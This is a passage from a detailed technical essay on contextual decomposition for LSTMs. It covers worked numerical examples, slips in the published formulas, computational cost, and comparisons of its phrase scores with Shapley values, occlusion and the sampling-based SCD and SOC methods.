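| Forget gate (bias) × old memory | 0.278 | $\beta^c$ | $\gamma^c$ |
| Forget gate (word two) × old memory | −0.132 | $\gamma^c$ | $\gamma^c$ |
| Input gate (word one) × candidate (word one) | 0.024 | $\beta^c$ | $\gamma^c$ |
| Input gate (bias) × candidate (word one) | 0.139 | $\beta^c$ | $\gamma^c$ |
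| Input gate (word one) × candidate (word two) | −0.071 | $\gamma^c$ | $\gamma^c$ |
| Input gate (word two) × candidate (word one) | −0.066 | $\gamma^c$ | $\gamma^c$ |
| Input gate (word two) × candidate (word two) | 0.199 | $\gamma^c$ | $\beta^c$ |
| Input gate (bias) × candidate (word two) | −0.418 | $\gamma^c$ | $\beta^c$ |

With word one in focus, the four in-focus products add up to $\beta^c_2 = 0.489$, and the other five to $\gamma^c_2 = -0.489$. Their shares of tanh($c_2$) are 0.453 and −0.454. Multiplying by the output gate, 0.347, gives

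$$\beta_2 = 0.157, \qquad \gamma_2 = -0.158.$$

When the second word is the chosen one, $\beta^c_2$ is −0.220 and $\gamma^c_2$ is 0.219, and the same last steps give $\beta_2 = -0.075$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.075$. So the first word pushes the output up and the second pushes it down by almost the same amount, which leaves the output near zero and makes neither effect visible from the output alone.

About a third of word one's 0.489 in the table is content that the network wrote at step two, after it had read the word (0.024 + 0.139 = 0.163). This content comes from the hidden state, which feeds word one back into the candidate. Word two has a negative input, and its shares of the input gate and the candidate are both negative, so the product of those shares is positive. By lowering the gate, word two reduces the size of the negative value it adds to the memory, so it contributes −0.220 instead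 of −0.418.

Three products contain both words, and they sum to −0.269. When only one word is in focus, whichever it is, these products go to $\gamma^c$, so the separate in-focus parts, 0.157 and −0.075, add up to 0.082 rather than to the output of −0.0002. When both words are in focus, the three products go to $\beta^c$, and the in-focus part is the whole output.

Because the biases are zero, most of the differences between versions don't affect this example, except for the one in the output gate. The bias product is zero, so its place in the table doesn't matter. Nor does it matter whether the bias comes first in every order, since adding zero doesn't change a sum.

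### The undivided output gate

The method splits the forget and input gates into shares, but multiplies both parts by the whole output gate. Murdoch and colleagues write that they could have split the output gate the same way as the forget gate, but that doing so did not improve their results. They give no figures for this. INK Lab's adaptation of the code also uses the whole output gate, and the lines for a split version are still in the file but commented out.

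Dividing it would mean keeping only the in-focus and bias shares of the gate for the in-focus part:

$$\beta_t = (o^\beta_t + o^b_t) \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t)$$

Everything else would go to $\gamma_t$. Jumelet and colleagues do divide the output gate, but their printed equation multiplies the gate's shares by $\beta^c_t$ without applying the tanh.

The choice has a large effect in the one-unit example. With word one in focus, the divided gate is 0.085 + 0.500 = 0.585 instead of 0.347, and $\beta_2$ rises from 0.157 to 0.265. With word two in focus, the gate is −0.238 + 0.500 = 0.262, and $\beta_2$ shrinks in magnitude from −0.075 to −0.057. The out-of-focus parts change by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the output stays at −0.0002.

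Applying the output gate whole is an exception to the sorting rule. When word two lowers the forget gate, the resulting loss of word one's memory (−0.132) goes to $\gamma^c$ because it involves both words, but when word two lowers the output gate in the same way, the loss (−0.238 × 0.453 = −0.108) stays in $\beta$. So the in-focus part depends on words outside the phrase through the output gate as well as through the shares.

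Leaving the output gate undivided can be justified. The gate does not change what the memory contains, only how much of it the network reads out at that step, and it is reasonable for a phrase's score to reflect how much of the phrase got through. But the same could be said of the forget gate, which the method treats differently. As far as I can tell, the output gate was left undivided only because this was simpler and worked as well in 2018. Anyone who compares scores from two implementations should check which version each one uses, since $\beta_t$ also feeds into the next step and the difference can build up over a long sentence.

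### Slips in the printed formulas

The main text of the 2018 paper correctly derives the update for a word in focus, but leaves the general case to an appendix whose formulas contain typos. The worst is in the out-of-focus part of the forget-gate product. The formula should add the term $L_\sigma(W_f x_t) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$ when the current word is outside the phrase, but Murdoch and colleagues reversed the inequalities, so the printed version adds it only when the word is strictly inside the phrase.

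Taken literally, the appendix leaves this product out of both parts at every word outside the phrase. In a phrase of three or more words, it also counts the product twice at each middle word. In the worked example, with word one in focus, the missing product is word two's reduction of the old memory, −0.132. Without it, the two parts of the cell state would add up to 0.132 instead of the actual −0.0005. Another condition in the appendix requires a word to come both before the phrase and after it, which should be "before or after", and the same formula has a stray bracket.

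The version in Murdoch's 2019 dissertation has different problems. It uses $V_f$ where it should use $W_f$, labels two quantities $\gamma^f_t$, and in places feeds the gates parts of the cell state instead of the hidden state. It also omits the product of $L_\sigma(V_i \beta_{t-1})$ and $L_{\tanh}(W_g x_t)$. If "very" and "good" are both in focus, this product represents the effect of "very" on how much of "good" enters the memory, so omitting it removes part of the interaction that the method is supposed to find.

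These errors don't cast doubt on the experiments, which ran on code and not on the appendix's formulas, but they matter to anyone who writes a new implementation from those formulas. A comment in INK Lab's code recommends checking that the in-focus and out-of-focus scores add up to the model's logits minus the output bias. Any of the missing or doubled products would make this check fail.

The check can't detect a product assigned to the wrong part, because moving a product from one part to the other doesn't change the sum. It also misses some wrong shares, including those from the misprinted two-term formula. If the program computes $\gamma$ by subtracting $\beta$ from the hidden state, the check is useless because the sum will always equal the hidden state. The recursion provides two better tests. When no words are in focus, $\beta$ should be zero at every step. When all the words are in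 focus and the program uses the later treatment of the bias product, $\gamma$ should be zero at every step.

### What it costs

Each run of the recursion scores one set of words. Singh and colleagues say a run takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, which is consistent with a count of the operations. At each word, an LSTM does eight matrix-vector multiplications, two for each of its three gates and two for the candidate. The decomposition adds three more because it applies $V_f$, $V_i$ and $V_g$ to $\beta_{t-1}$ and $\gamma_{t-1}$ separately. The output gate needs no extra multiplication because it uses only their sum.

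Murdoch and colleagues' sentiment model had word vectors of length 300 and hidden states of length 168. At those sizes, the three additional products increase the number of multiplications in the matrix products by about 27%. Computing the shares also requires evaluating each sigmoid and tanh several times, instead of once as in the ordinary network, but these functions act on single numbers and take little computation by comparison.

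Scoring many phrases from the same sentence can take even less computation. One ordinary pass gives the total input to every gate, and these totals are the same whichever words are in focus. A program can store them, compute only the in-focus inputs for each new phrase, and subtract to get the out-of-focus inputs. This leaves three matrix products per word but gives up the check described above. Since $\beta$ is zero until the phrase begins, the recursion can start at the phrase's first word.

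The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of word sets, because each set needs its own run over the text. A 20-word sentence has 210 unbroken phrases, counting single words, which is manageable, but it has 1,048,575 possible sets of words. A 40-word review has 820 unbroken phrases, while a 160-word review has 12,880, and each run covers a text four times as long. Murdoch and colleagues reported their results on Yelp reviews only for texts of at most 40 words, for computational reasons, though the average review in the collection was about 160 words long.

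Adding up the scores of a phrase's words doesn't give the phrase's score, as the worked example shows, so each phrase needs its own run with all of its words in focus at once. For example, diagnnose follows each word separately against all the others combined, so a 20-word sentence has 20 two-part splits. These give a score for each word but not for longer phrases.

### Word sets with gaps

The words in focus don't have to be adjacent, because $s_t$ can switch on and off any number of times. INK Lab's function accepts a list of intervals and treats a word as in focus if it falls in any of them.

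In "not very good", for example, "not" and "good" can be in focus and "very" out of focus. At "very", the word's input goes to the out-of-focus part, while the part of the memory due to "not" passes through at the default rate. At "good", the in-focus input contains both the new word and what remains of "not" in the hidden state. If "not" lowers the input gate, the product of its share of the gate and the share of "good" in the candidate is in focus. Products of "very" with either of the other words go to $\gamma^c$.

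The LSTM still processes all three words of "not very good", every gate keeps the value it had in the full sentence, and "good" still comes two steps after "not". The score for "not" and "good" measures the pair's contribution to the prediction for "not very good", which can differ from the score the model would give to the text "not good".

### Stacked layers

Many LSTMs have more than one layer, and each layer reads the hidden states of the one below in place of word vectors. The language model that Jumelet and colleagues analysed had two layers of 650 units each. In the upper layer, the current input is no longer simply in or out of focus. It is itself a sum of two parts, which the first layer's recursion has already found. Each part joins its own side. If the superscripts (1) and (2) mark the layers, the inputs to the second layer's gates are

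$$u^k_t = V_k \beta^{(2)}_{t-1} + W_k \beta^{(1)}_t, \qquad v^k_t = V_k \gamma^{(2)}_{t-1} + W_k \gamma^{(1)}_t,$$

where the matrices are those of the second layer. Everything from step 2 onwards stays the same. The switch $s_t$ appears only in the bias product, which still depends on whether the word at that position is in focus.

A phrase can therefore affect the second layer by two routes at every later word. One is through its part of the second layer's hidden state from the previous word, and the other is through its part of the first layer's hidden state at the current word. At each word, the first layer's hidden state must be split before the second's, which is the same order the network uses to compute them when it makes a prediction.

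## If the two parts always add up, what is lost?

The sum β + γ equals the LSTM's state exactly for any network and sentence, but how much of the sum goes to β depends on rules that people chose, and other reasonable rules give different answers. Murdoch and colleagues are therefore right to call contextual decomposition exact, since they are describing the sum. Saphra and Lopez are also right to call it "only an approximation", since they are describing the split.

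### Why the sum is exact

Saphra and Lopez checked the sum in their own models. They computed logits from each of the two parts, $v_\beta$ and $v_\gamma$, and compared the total with the model's actual logits $v$:

$$\frac{\lVert (v_\beta + v_\gamma) - v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The mean error was below 0.00001. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, attributed the low error to LSTMs behaving roughly linearly on natural text.

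The rules of the recursion guarantee that the two parts add up, whether or not the network is linear, so the sum would be just as exact for a network with random weights. It is also exact in the one-unit network of the worked example, which is far from linear. There, the first word raises the output by 0.291 if a zero follows it, but by only 0.054 if the second word follows it. Saphra and Lopez presumably measured rounding error, since neural networks usually run on numbers with about seven significant digits.

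They also warn that this check misses another kind of error, in how the method divides credit between the words in focus and their interactions with other words. Such errors could affect their own measure of how strongly words depend on each other, which is built from this division.

### Why the division is a choice

The one-unit network reads two words, with inputs 1 and −1, and its output is −0.0002. Here are four ways to split that output with word one in focus:

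| Rules | β | γ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 rules | 0.157 | −0.158 | −0.0002 |
| Output gate divided too | 0.265 | −0.265 | −0.0002 |
| Each sigmoid and tanh divided in proportion to its inputs | 0.181 | −0.181 | −0.0002 |
| Everything assigned to β | −0.0002 | 0 | −0.0002 |

All four pass the check, but the last is useless. The other three are defensible. The third row uses integrated gradients instead of Shapley values inside every sigmoid and tanh. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two rules on the function min($x_1$, $x_2$), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Although integrated gradients is their own method, they call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

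The choice can matter a great deal in a real model. Jumelet and colleagues tested whether a language model's preference for a singular or plural verb came from the subject of the sentence. In one version, they kept only the subject's contribution, without any products with a bias. On the simplest sentences with singular subjects, this contribution favoured the correct verb 7.7% of the time when the bias came first in every order. When they averaged over all orders, the figure was 69.7%, or 86.3% without the output layer's bias. The full model was the same in each case and was always right. Their main conclusions held under both conventions, but a percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

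### What the in-focus part leaves out

The most serious loss is a word's effect on what the network does with other words. Suppose an LSTM had learned to clear its memory at "but", and that "but" affected only the forget gate. Under the 2018 rules, "but" would score zero even if it erased everything the network had stored. The erasure is a product of the forget gate's share for "but" and the memory of earlier words, and the rules assign all such products to γ.

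In Jumelet and colleagues' example, "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends only on "boys", but the words in between affect when the network should use that information. The 2018 rules remove the interactions between "boys" and those words from the score for "boys".

A word that affects only the output gate also scores zero, whether or not the method divides that gate. If the method doesn't divide the gate, the word still changes other words' scores, as the second word does in the worked example.

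Averaging over orders also hides whether an input to a gate was essential or redundant. If a tanh has two inputs of 5, each gets a share of 0.5, but removing either one would change the output by less than 0.0001. A single input of 0.549 also gets a share of 0.5, but removing it would reduce the output to zero.

The biases cause a different problem, because they determine what an input of zero means. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares two equivalent linear models, one that codes "male" as 0 and one that codes it as 1. Both models make the same prediction for the same man, but with a baseline of all zeros, being male contributes nothing to the first model's prediction and −10 to the second's.

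Contextual decomposition has a built-in baseline of zero because it treats a term as absent from a gate when the term's input is zero. In the one-unit network, suppose we add 1 to both words, so that their inputs are 2 and 0, and lower every bias from 0 to −1. Each gate receives the same total as before, so the network's output doesn't change. But the second word now adds nothing to any gate, and its score under the 2018 rules changes from −0.075 to exactly 0. The later treatment of the bias product reduces this effect, giving a score of −0.070.

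### How the choices compound

Small differences between conventions grow over a sentence, because at every word the method multiplies what is left in $\beta^c$ by part of the forget gate. Suppose the gate's input is 1 from the bias, 2 from words outside the phrase, and 0 from the phrase, so its value is 0.953. The 2018 sorting rule then multiplies $\beta^c$ by the bias share alone, which is 0.731 if the bias is counted first and 0.651 if all orders are averaged. Both shares include the sigmoid's value of ½ at zero input.

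After one word, the first convention leaves 12% more in $\beta^c$ than the second. If the gate stays the same for ten words, 4.4% of the original memory is left in $\beta^c$ under the first convention and 1.4% under the second, a factor of about three. After twenty words, the factor is ten. The network itself still holds 62% of the memory after ten words, and the two parts add up exactly throughout. In a real LSTM, $\beta$ also feeds back into the gates, so the shares at later words would differ as well.

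### Why local Shapley values don't give global ones

Although the shares of a single tanh are exact Shapley values, repeating the calculation through the network doesn't give the Shapley value of the chosen words for the final output.

A function with no gates shows why. Take $(x_1 + x_2)^4$ with inputs 1 and 2, so that the output is 81. With $x_1$ alone the output would be 1, and with $x_2$ alone it would be 16. The Shapley values are therefore

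$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(81 - 16) = 33, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(16) + \tfrac{1}{2}(81 - 1) = 48.$$

We can also compute the same function in two steps, by squaring the sum and then squaring the result. The first square is 9, with Shapley values of 3 and 6. Dividing the second square between inputs of 3 and 6 gives 27 and 54. These also add up to 81, but they differ from the Shapley values of the whole function, 33 and 48, because the second step treats $x_1$ as a contribution of 3, whereas the first square would be 1 if $x_1$ were the only input.

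So the scores depend on how a program arranges the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that always produce the same outputs should get the same scores, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it because of the chain rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues say fails in general for differences over finite steps. Their formula doesn't show this failure, because with one variable at each stage the intermediate differences cancel. The rule can fail only when there are two or more inputs, as in the example above.

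The same thing happens in the one-unit LSTM. At the second step, each sigmoid gate would be 0.591 if only the first word were present, and the candidate update would be 0.354. The method instead multiplies 0.585 (the first word's share plus the bias share) by a candidate share of 0.278. Both factors are averages over different situations, and the network never computes with them.

A second difference is that contextual decomposition uses Shapley values only for sigmoids and tanhs, not for products. The Shapley value of a product would give each word half of each cross-term, while the 2018 rules give none of it to a single word in focus. Even if I divide every product by the Shapley rule as well, including those with the output gate, word one gets 0.144, while its Shapley value for the whole network is 0.172.

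Other methods that work layer by layer have the same limitation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values for parts of a network into scores for the whole, and describes the combining step as a linear approximation. The step is exact when the later part is linear, so multiplying β by the output matrix adds no error of this kind. Chen, Lundberg and Lee proved in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) that an extended version of Deep SHAP preserves the total at every stage, but they warn that it may not satisfy other desirable axioms, including implementation invariance. They suggest using it for debugging and for finding leads to investigate, and prefer exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. That seems like good advice for contextual decomposition too.

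Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, measured how far such scores can be from exact Shapley values. They built networks whose layers compute Shapley values as part of making a prediction. On a data set with eight features, the scores from their single-layer networks differed from the exact values by an average of 0.0000002. For their multilayer networks the average difference was 0.05, even though those scores also added up to the output. The survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues calls such layer-by-layer estimates biased. Methods that sample subsets of the inputs become more accurate with more samples, but layer-by-layer methods have no comparable setting to increase.

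### Four numbers for the same word

Here are four ways to score each word in the one-unit network, with an input of zero standing for an absent word:

| Method | Word one | Word two | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.157 | −0.075 | The part of this output credited to the word under the 2018 rules |
| Occlusion | 0.054 | −0.291 | The change in output when the word joins the other one |
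| The word alone | 0.291 | −0.054 | The output when the other input is zero |
| Whole-network Shapley value | 0.172 | −0.173 | The word's average effect over both orders of adding the words |

The last three come from four runs of the network, which outputs 0 with neither word, 0.291 with word one alone, −0.054 with word two alone and −0.0002 with both. For word one, occlusion gives −0.0002 − (−0.054) = 0.054. With only two words, the Shapley value is the average of the occlusion score and the score for the word alone, so for word one it is ½(0.054 + 0.291) = 0.172. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) treats these three as different ways to summarise what happens when inputs are removed.

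The four methods differ on which word matters more. Occlusion scores the second word much higher than the first. Scoring each word alone puts the first ahead by the same margin, and the Shapley values are almost equal. Contextual decomposition also favors the first word, giving it about twice the weight of the second.

Its score for the first word is still only a little over half of the 0.291 that the word produces alone. Most of the gap comes from the output gate. The first word's share of the final tanh is 0.453, and the method multiplies it by 0.347, the gate's value in the actual run. If the second input were zero, the gate would be 0.591 and the score would be 0.268, much closer to 0.291.

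None of the four is the true contribution. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) argues that Shapley values give the most complete summary of how a model works, but concedes that users can find them hard to interpret. The three methods other than contextual decomposition also depend on what replaces an absent word. In a real LSTM, a zero vector may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar combinations of inputs can distort Shapley values. Contextual decomposition has the advantage of never running the network on an altered sentence.

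That is also why its scores can't be used to predict what the network would do with a different sentence. The first word has a β score of 0.157, but the output would be 0.291 without the second word, and removing the first word would lower the output by 0.054. As Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, a word's β can itself change when the other words do. If the second input were 1 instead of −1, the output would be 0.651, which no combination of the scores in the table would have predicted. Running the network on the new sentence is a better way to find out how it responds, and takes only one forward pass.

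## Does the in-focus part depend only on the words in focus?

No. In the one-unit network, we can keep the first word at 1, leave it in focus, and vary only the second word:

| Second word | Network's output | β for word one | β with the output gate divided too |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.0002 | 0.157 | 0.265 |
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.259 | 0.188 |

Some of the variation comes from the output gate, which the 2018 rules do not split. Splitting it changes the scores but does not make them equal.

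Jin and colleagues trace the dependence to the share formula, which averages two cases, one without γ and one with it. In the second case, the phrase's share depends on γ because γ sets the starting point on the gate's curve. The result feeds into the next step, where a new γ affects it again. They also find a similar problem in a later variant by Singh and colleagues, which splits each layer's bias in proportion to the sizes of the two inputs, so a larger γ leaves less of the bias for β.

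### Two requirements for phrase scores

Jin and colleagues wanted to explain predictions with a tree of scores that starts from single words and joins them into longer phrases until it reaches the whole sentence. They proposed two requirements for the score $\phi(p, x)$ that such a tree gives to phrase $p$ in sentence $x$.

The first is non-additivity, meaning that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores:

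$$\phi(p, x) \neq \sum_{x_i \in p} \phi(x_i, x)$$

This requirement makes sense if it means that the scores must be able to differ from the sum when the words interact, and contextual decomposition meets it in that sense. Read literally, the requirement is too strict, because the sum is the right answer in a linear model.

It fails the other one, context independence. If two sentences $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ both contain the phrase, its score should be the same in both:

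$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$$

The argument for making the in-focus part depend only on the words in focus comes from game theory. The surplus from combining two phrases is the score of the combination minus the score of each phrase on its own. If the score of "good" already includes some of the effect of "not", the subtraction gives the wrong surplus.

The error can be large in the one-unit network. With inputs 1 and −1, the words' separate β scores add up to 0.082 and the output is about zero, so the surplus appears to be −0.082 under contextual decomposition. But the network's outputs for each word alone are 0.291 and −0.054, which give a surplus of −0.237, about three times as large.

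### Should a score ignore the rest of the sentence?

The game-theory argument supports a weaker requirement than the one Jin and colleagues adopt. Measuring how "not" and "good" combine requires only that each word's score not depend on the other word, so the remaining words could stay as they are. Jin and colleagues extend the requirement to the whole context because a phrase in their tree may later combine with any of the words around it.

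Scores that are fully independent of context suit some purposes. They make it easier to check whether a classifier has learned to treat a particular word as negative in general, and they can be compared across sentences.

Requiring the in-focus part to depend only on the words in focus is strange if the aim is to explain one prediction. When the LSTM that clears its memory at "but" processes a review that begins "The acting is superb, but", the word "superb" no longer has any effect on the output after "but". A context-independent score for "superb" would still be as high as in a rave review. Such a score would also have to average the different senses of an ambiguous word like "cheap", which is praise for a flight and criticism of a joke.

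Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, from local ones, which explain its decision on one input. Jin and colleagues accept that context independence makes their problem a global one, but argue that global scores can explain a single prediction well when arranged in a tree. Their argument is partly right because a longer phrase leaves less context to ignore, and the score for the whole sentence is specific to that sentence. The whole tree therefore helps explain the particular prediction, but a low branch on its own does not show that phrase's effect on the output.

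Contextual decomposition achieves neither of the two aims. β is not the phrase's full effect in this sentence, because it excludes the products of the phrase with other words. It is also not the phrase's effect on its own, because other words still influence it through the shares and the output gate. This seems a more serious objection than the failure of context independence by itself.

### Averaging over other contexts

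To remove the dependence on one particular context, Jin and colleagues average over many. They define the importance of a phrase, independent of its $N$ neighbouring words, as

$$\phi(p, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\big[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, $x_{-\delta}$ is the sentence without those neighbours, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of replacement neighbours, and $\setminus p$ means the phrase is missing. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", with one neighbour on each side, a program would replace "is" and "interesting" with other plausible words, measure the effect of "very" each time, and average the results.

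A language model trained on the classifier's training text generates replacements that fit both the phrase and the remaining words in the sentence. Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples of 10 neighbouring words for each phrase, as a compromise between accuracy and computation. Words further away stay the same, so the scores are only approximately independent of context.

Sampling and contextual decomposition, or SCD, applies this idea inside the network. For each sampled sentence, it runs the classifier and records the input $h$ to every sigmoid and tanh. It then replaces the share formula's two cases with an average over the samples:

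$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\sigma(h_k) - \sigma(h_k - \beta)\big]$$

$K$ is the number of samples, and γ now includes the bias. Suppose β is 1 inside a tanh, and γ is −1, 0 and 2 in three sampled sentences. Adding β raises the tanh by 0.762, 0.762 and 0.031, so β's share is the average, 0.518, whatever γ is in the actual sentence. The two-case formula would give 0.762 if the actual γ were −1 and 0.396 if it were 2.

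SCD treats the products of gates in the same way. For two vectors that each have an in-focus and an out-of-focus part, the in-focus part of their product is

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma_1, \gamma_2}\big[(\beta_1 + \gamma_1) \odot (\beta_2 + \gamma_2) - \gamma_1 \odot \gamma_2\big].$$

Multiplying this out, with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ held fixed, gives

$$\beta' = \beta_1 \odot \beta_2 + \beta_1 \odot \mathbb{E}[\gamma_2] + \mathbb{E}[\gamma_1] \odot \beta_2.$$

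The 2018 rule has the same form but uses the bias shares where SCD uses the two averages. SCD therefore includes the phrase's interactions with other words, at their typical level across the sampled contexts.

In the earlier example, where other words held the forget gate at 0.99, the 2018 rule left only about 4% of a phrase's memory in $\beta^c$ after ten words. SCD leaves about 90% if the gate also averages 0.99 across the sampled sentences.

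### The same idea without the network's equations

Sampling and occlusion, or SOC, needs only the model's outputs. For each of the $K$ sampled contexts, it runs the model once with the phrase and once with padding tokens (blanks) in the phrase's place, $0_p$:

$$\phi(p, x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}^{(k)}_\delta) - s(x_{-\{\delta, p\}};\, \hat{x}^{(k)}_\delta;\, 0_p)\big]$$

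SOC would be ordinary occlusion if the original context were the only sample. It works on any text classifier, and since it never splits a hidden state, it needs no rules for shares or products. But it is no longer a decomposition, so it gives no β and γ at each step and can't show where in the sentence the network stored or lost a contribution.

Both methods take much more computation than the original contextual decomposition. With 20 samples, SOC needs 40 runs of the classifier per phrase, and SCD needs 20 runs plus a decomposition. The binary parse tree of a 20-word sentence contains 39 words and phrases, so scoring all of them with SOC takes about 1,500 runs, compared with 39 for contextual decomposition. The language model also has to generate up to 200 replacement words for each phrase.

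### How much did the scores improve?

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on one-layer LSTMs and on BERT, a pretrained transformer. They used film reviews from SST-2 (the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), Yelp reviews, and TACRED, a data set for relation extraction. In relation extraction, the model decides, for example, whether a sentence describes two people as siblings. For Yelp and TACRED, they applied the methods to samples of 500 sentences, each at most 40 words long.

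To evaluate each method on single words, they correlated its scores with the coefficients of a linear model trained on word counts, as Murdoch and colleagues had done in 2018. For phrases, they correlated the scores with the treebank's human ratings of how positive or negative each phrase is, which they had kept out of the classifiers' training. They also added a simple baseline, which runs the model on the phrase alone and uses the output as the phrase's score.

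| Method | SST-2 LSTM, words | SST-2 LSTM, phrases | SST-2 BERT, words | SST-2 BERT, phrases | Yelp LSTM, words | TACRED LSTM, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.623 | 0.473 | 0.233 | 0.307 | 0.745 | 0.651 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 0.490 | 0.223 | 0.408 | 0.694 | 0.576 |
| Phrase alone | 0.680 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.489 | 0.791 | 0.577 |
| GradSHAP | 0.702 | 0.540 | 0.507 | 0.599 | 0.739 | 0.665 |
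| SCD | 0.715 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.602 | 0.779 | 0.682 |
| SOC | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.735 |

SCD outperforms contextual decomposition in every column, and by a wide margin on BERT. The correlations rose with more samples and more replaced neighbours, but levelled off once the replaced region was large. Jin and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that words seldom interact with distant words.

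On the LSTMs, however, scoring the phrase alone gave most of the improvement with almost no computation. It did nearly as well as SCD on the treebank's phrases (0.559 against 0.566) and slightly better on Yelp. It also meets both requirements exactly, since a phrase without a context can't depend on one. GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with Shapley values, scores each word and adds up the scores for a phrase, so it violates non-additivity altogether. It still came close to SCD on phrases, on both the LSTM and BERT, so agreement with human phrase ratings is weak evidence that a method has captured interactions.

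The word test also favors scores that don't vary with context, because a linear model gives each word the same coefficient in every sentence. When Jin and colleagues averaged each word's scores over the treebank's 2,210 test sentences, contextual decomposition reached 0.696 on the LSTM and SCD reached 0.735. Averaging shrank the gap between them from 0.092 to 0.039, which suggests that much of SCD's advantage there came from its scores varying less across sentences. On BERT the gap stayed large, at 0.560 against 0.364.

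A model's score for a phrase alone can be unreliable because classifiers learn from whole sentences and may not behave sensibly on fragments. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual reviews and also on isolated words with their labels reversed. Its accuracy on reviews was unchanged, but its phrase-alone scores now had a correlation of −0.38 with the linear model's coefficients, while SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60. Nobody would train a classifier this way in practice, but the experiment shows that a model can treat a word differently in isolation and in a sentence. BERT's low word score in the table suggests that something similar can happen with ordinary training.

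They also asked people to rank four explanations by how much each would make them trust the model, with 4 points for the best and 1 for the worst. For BERT on film reviews, SOC ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP and the variant by Singh and colleagues. For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked first, well ahead of contextual decomposition and the phrase alone ($p < 10^{-6}$). These rankings measure how convincing the explanations looked, and because people can't see inside the model, they may prefer a tidy explanation to an accurate one.

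### Later tests and criticisms

Other researchers have tested SOC more than SCD, and mostly on BERT. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, compared both with their own score, ArchAttribute. It takes the model's output when every word outside the phrase is replaced with a neutral token, and subtracts the output for a text of only neutral tokens. For the invented classifier in the "not very good" table, this gives "very good" its score of +3.

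They used the same kinds of correlation as Jin and colleagues, but only for the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. ArchAttribute did best on BERT, with 0.809 for words and 0.836 for phrases, compared with 0.768 and 0.794 for SOC and 0.709 and 0.742 for SCD. It is closely related to the phrase-alone baseline, which Jin and colleagues had found to be poor on BERT. One difference is that ArchAttribute keeps the sentence's length and the phrase's position. *H-Sets* still used ArchAttribute as a comparison method for images in 2026.

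Tsang and colleagues also object that contextual decomposition, SCD and SOC lack completeness, because the scores of separate groups of words need not add up to the change in output from a neutral text. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a survey, lists six such properties and credits SOC with only one, implementation invariance, and the other two methods with none. But completeness is hard to achieve when words interact, and ArchAttribute achieves it only for groups that do not interact with one another. In the "not very good" table, it gives −0.5 to "not" and +3 to "very good", which add up to 2.5, but the whole phrase scores −1. The three words would have to form a single group for completeness to hold.

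Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, point out that SOC varies the context but still replaces the phrase with padding, so the model has to judge a text unlike those it learned from. In their example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Blanking the second comma lowered this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. They instead replace the missing word with every likely alternative, weighting each by its probability according to BERT. In 500 explanations, this reduced the average score of neutral words from 0.175 with blanks to 0.053.

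Jin and colleagues also considered sampling replacements for the phrase itself, but found no evidence that it improved SOC's results. SCD subtracts β inside the network, so it avoids blanks, but the remainder, $h - \beta$, may also be a value that no real sentence would produce.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, tested explanations of BERT by deleting the words with the highest scores and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film reviews, the average fall was 0.110 for SOC and 0.328 for their own method. Their method scores words partly by the effect of deleting them, which gave it an advantage in this test. Deletion also measures a word's effect in one sentence, which SOC deliberately averages away. This averaging can't fully explain SOC's low result, since five other methods, including one based on leaving words out, produced average falls between 0.090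 and 0.135.

SOC has done better in work on abusive language. *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of explanation in English and Italian and recommended SOC and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

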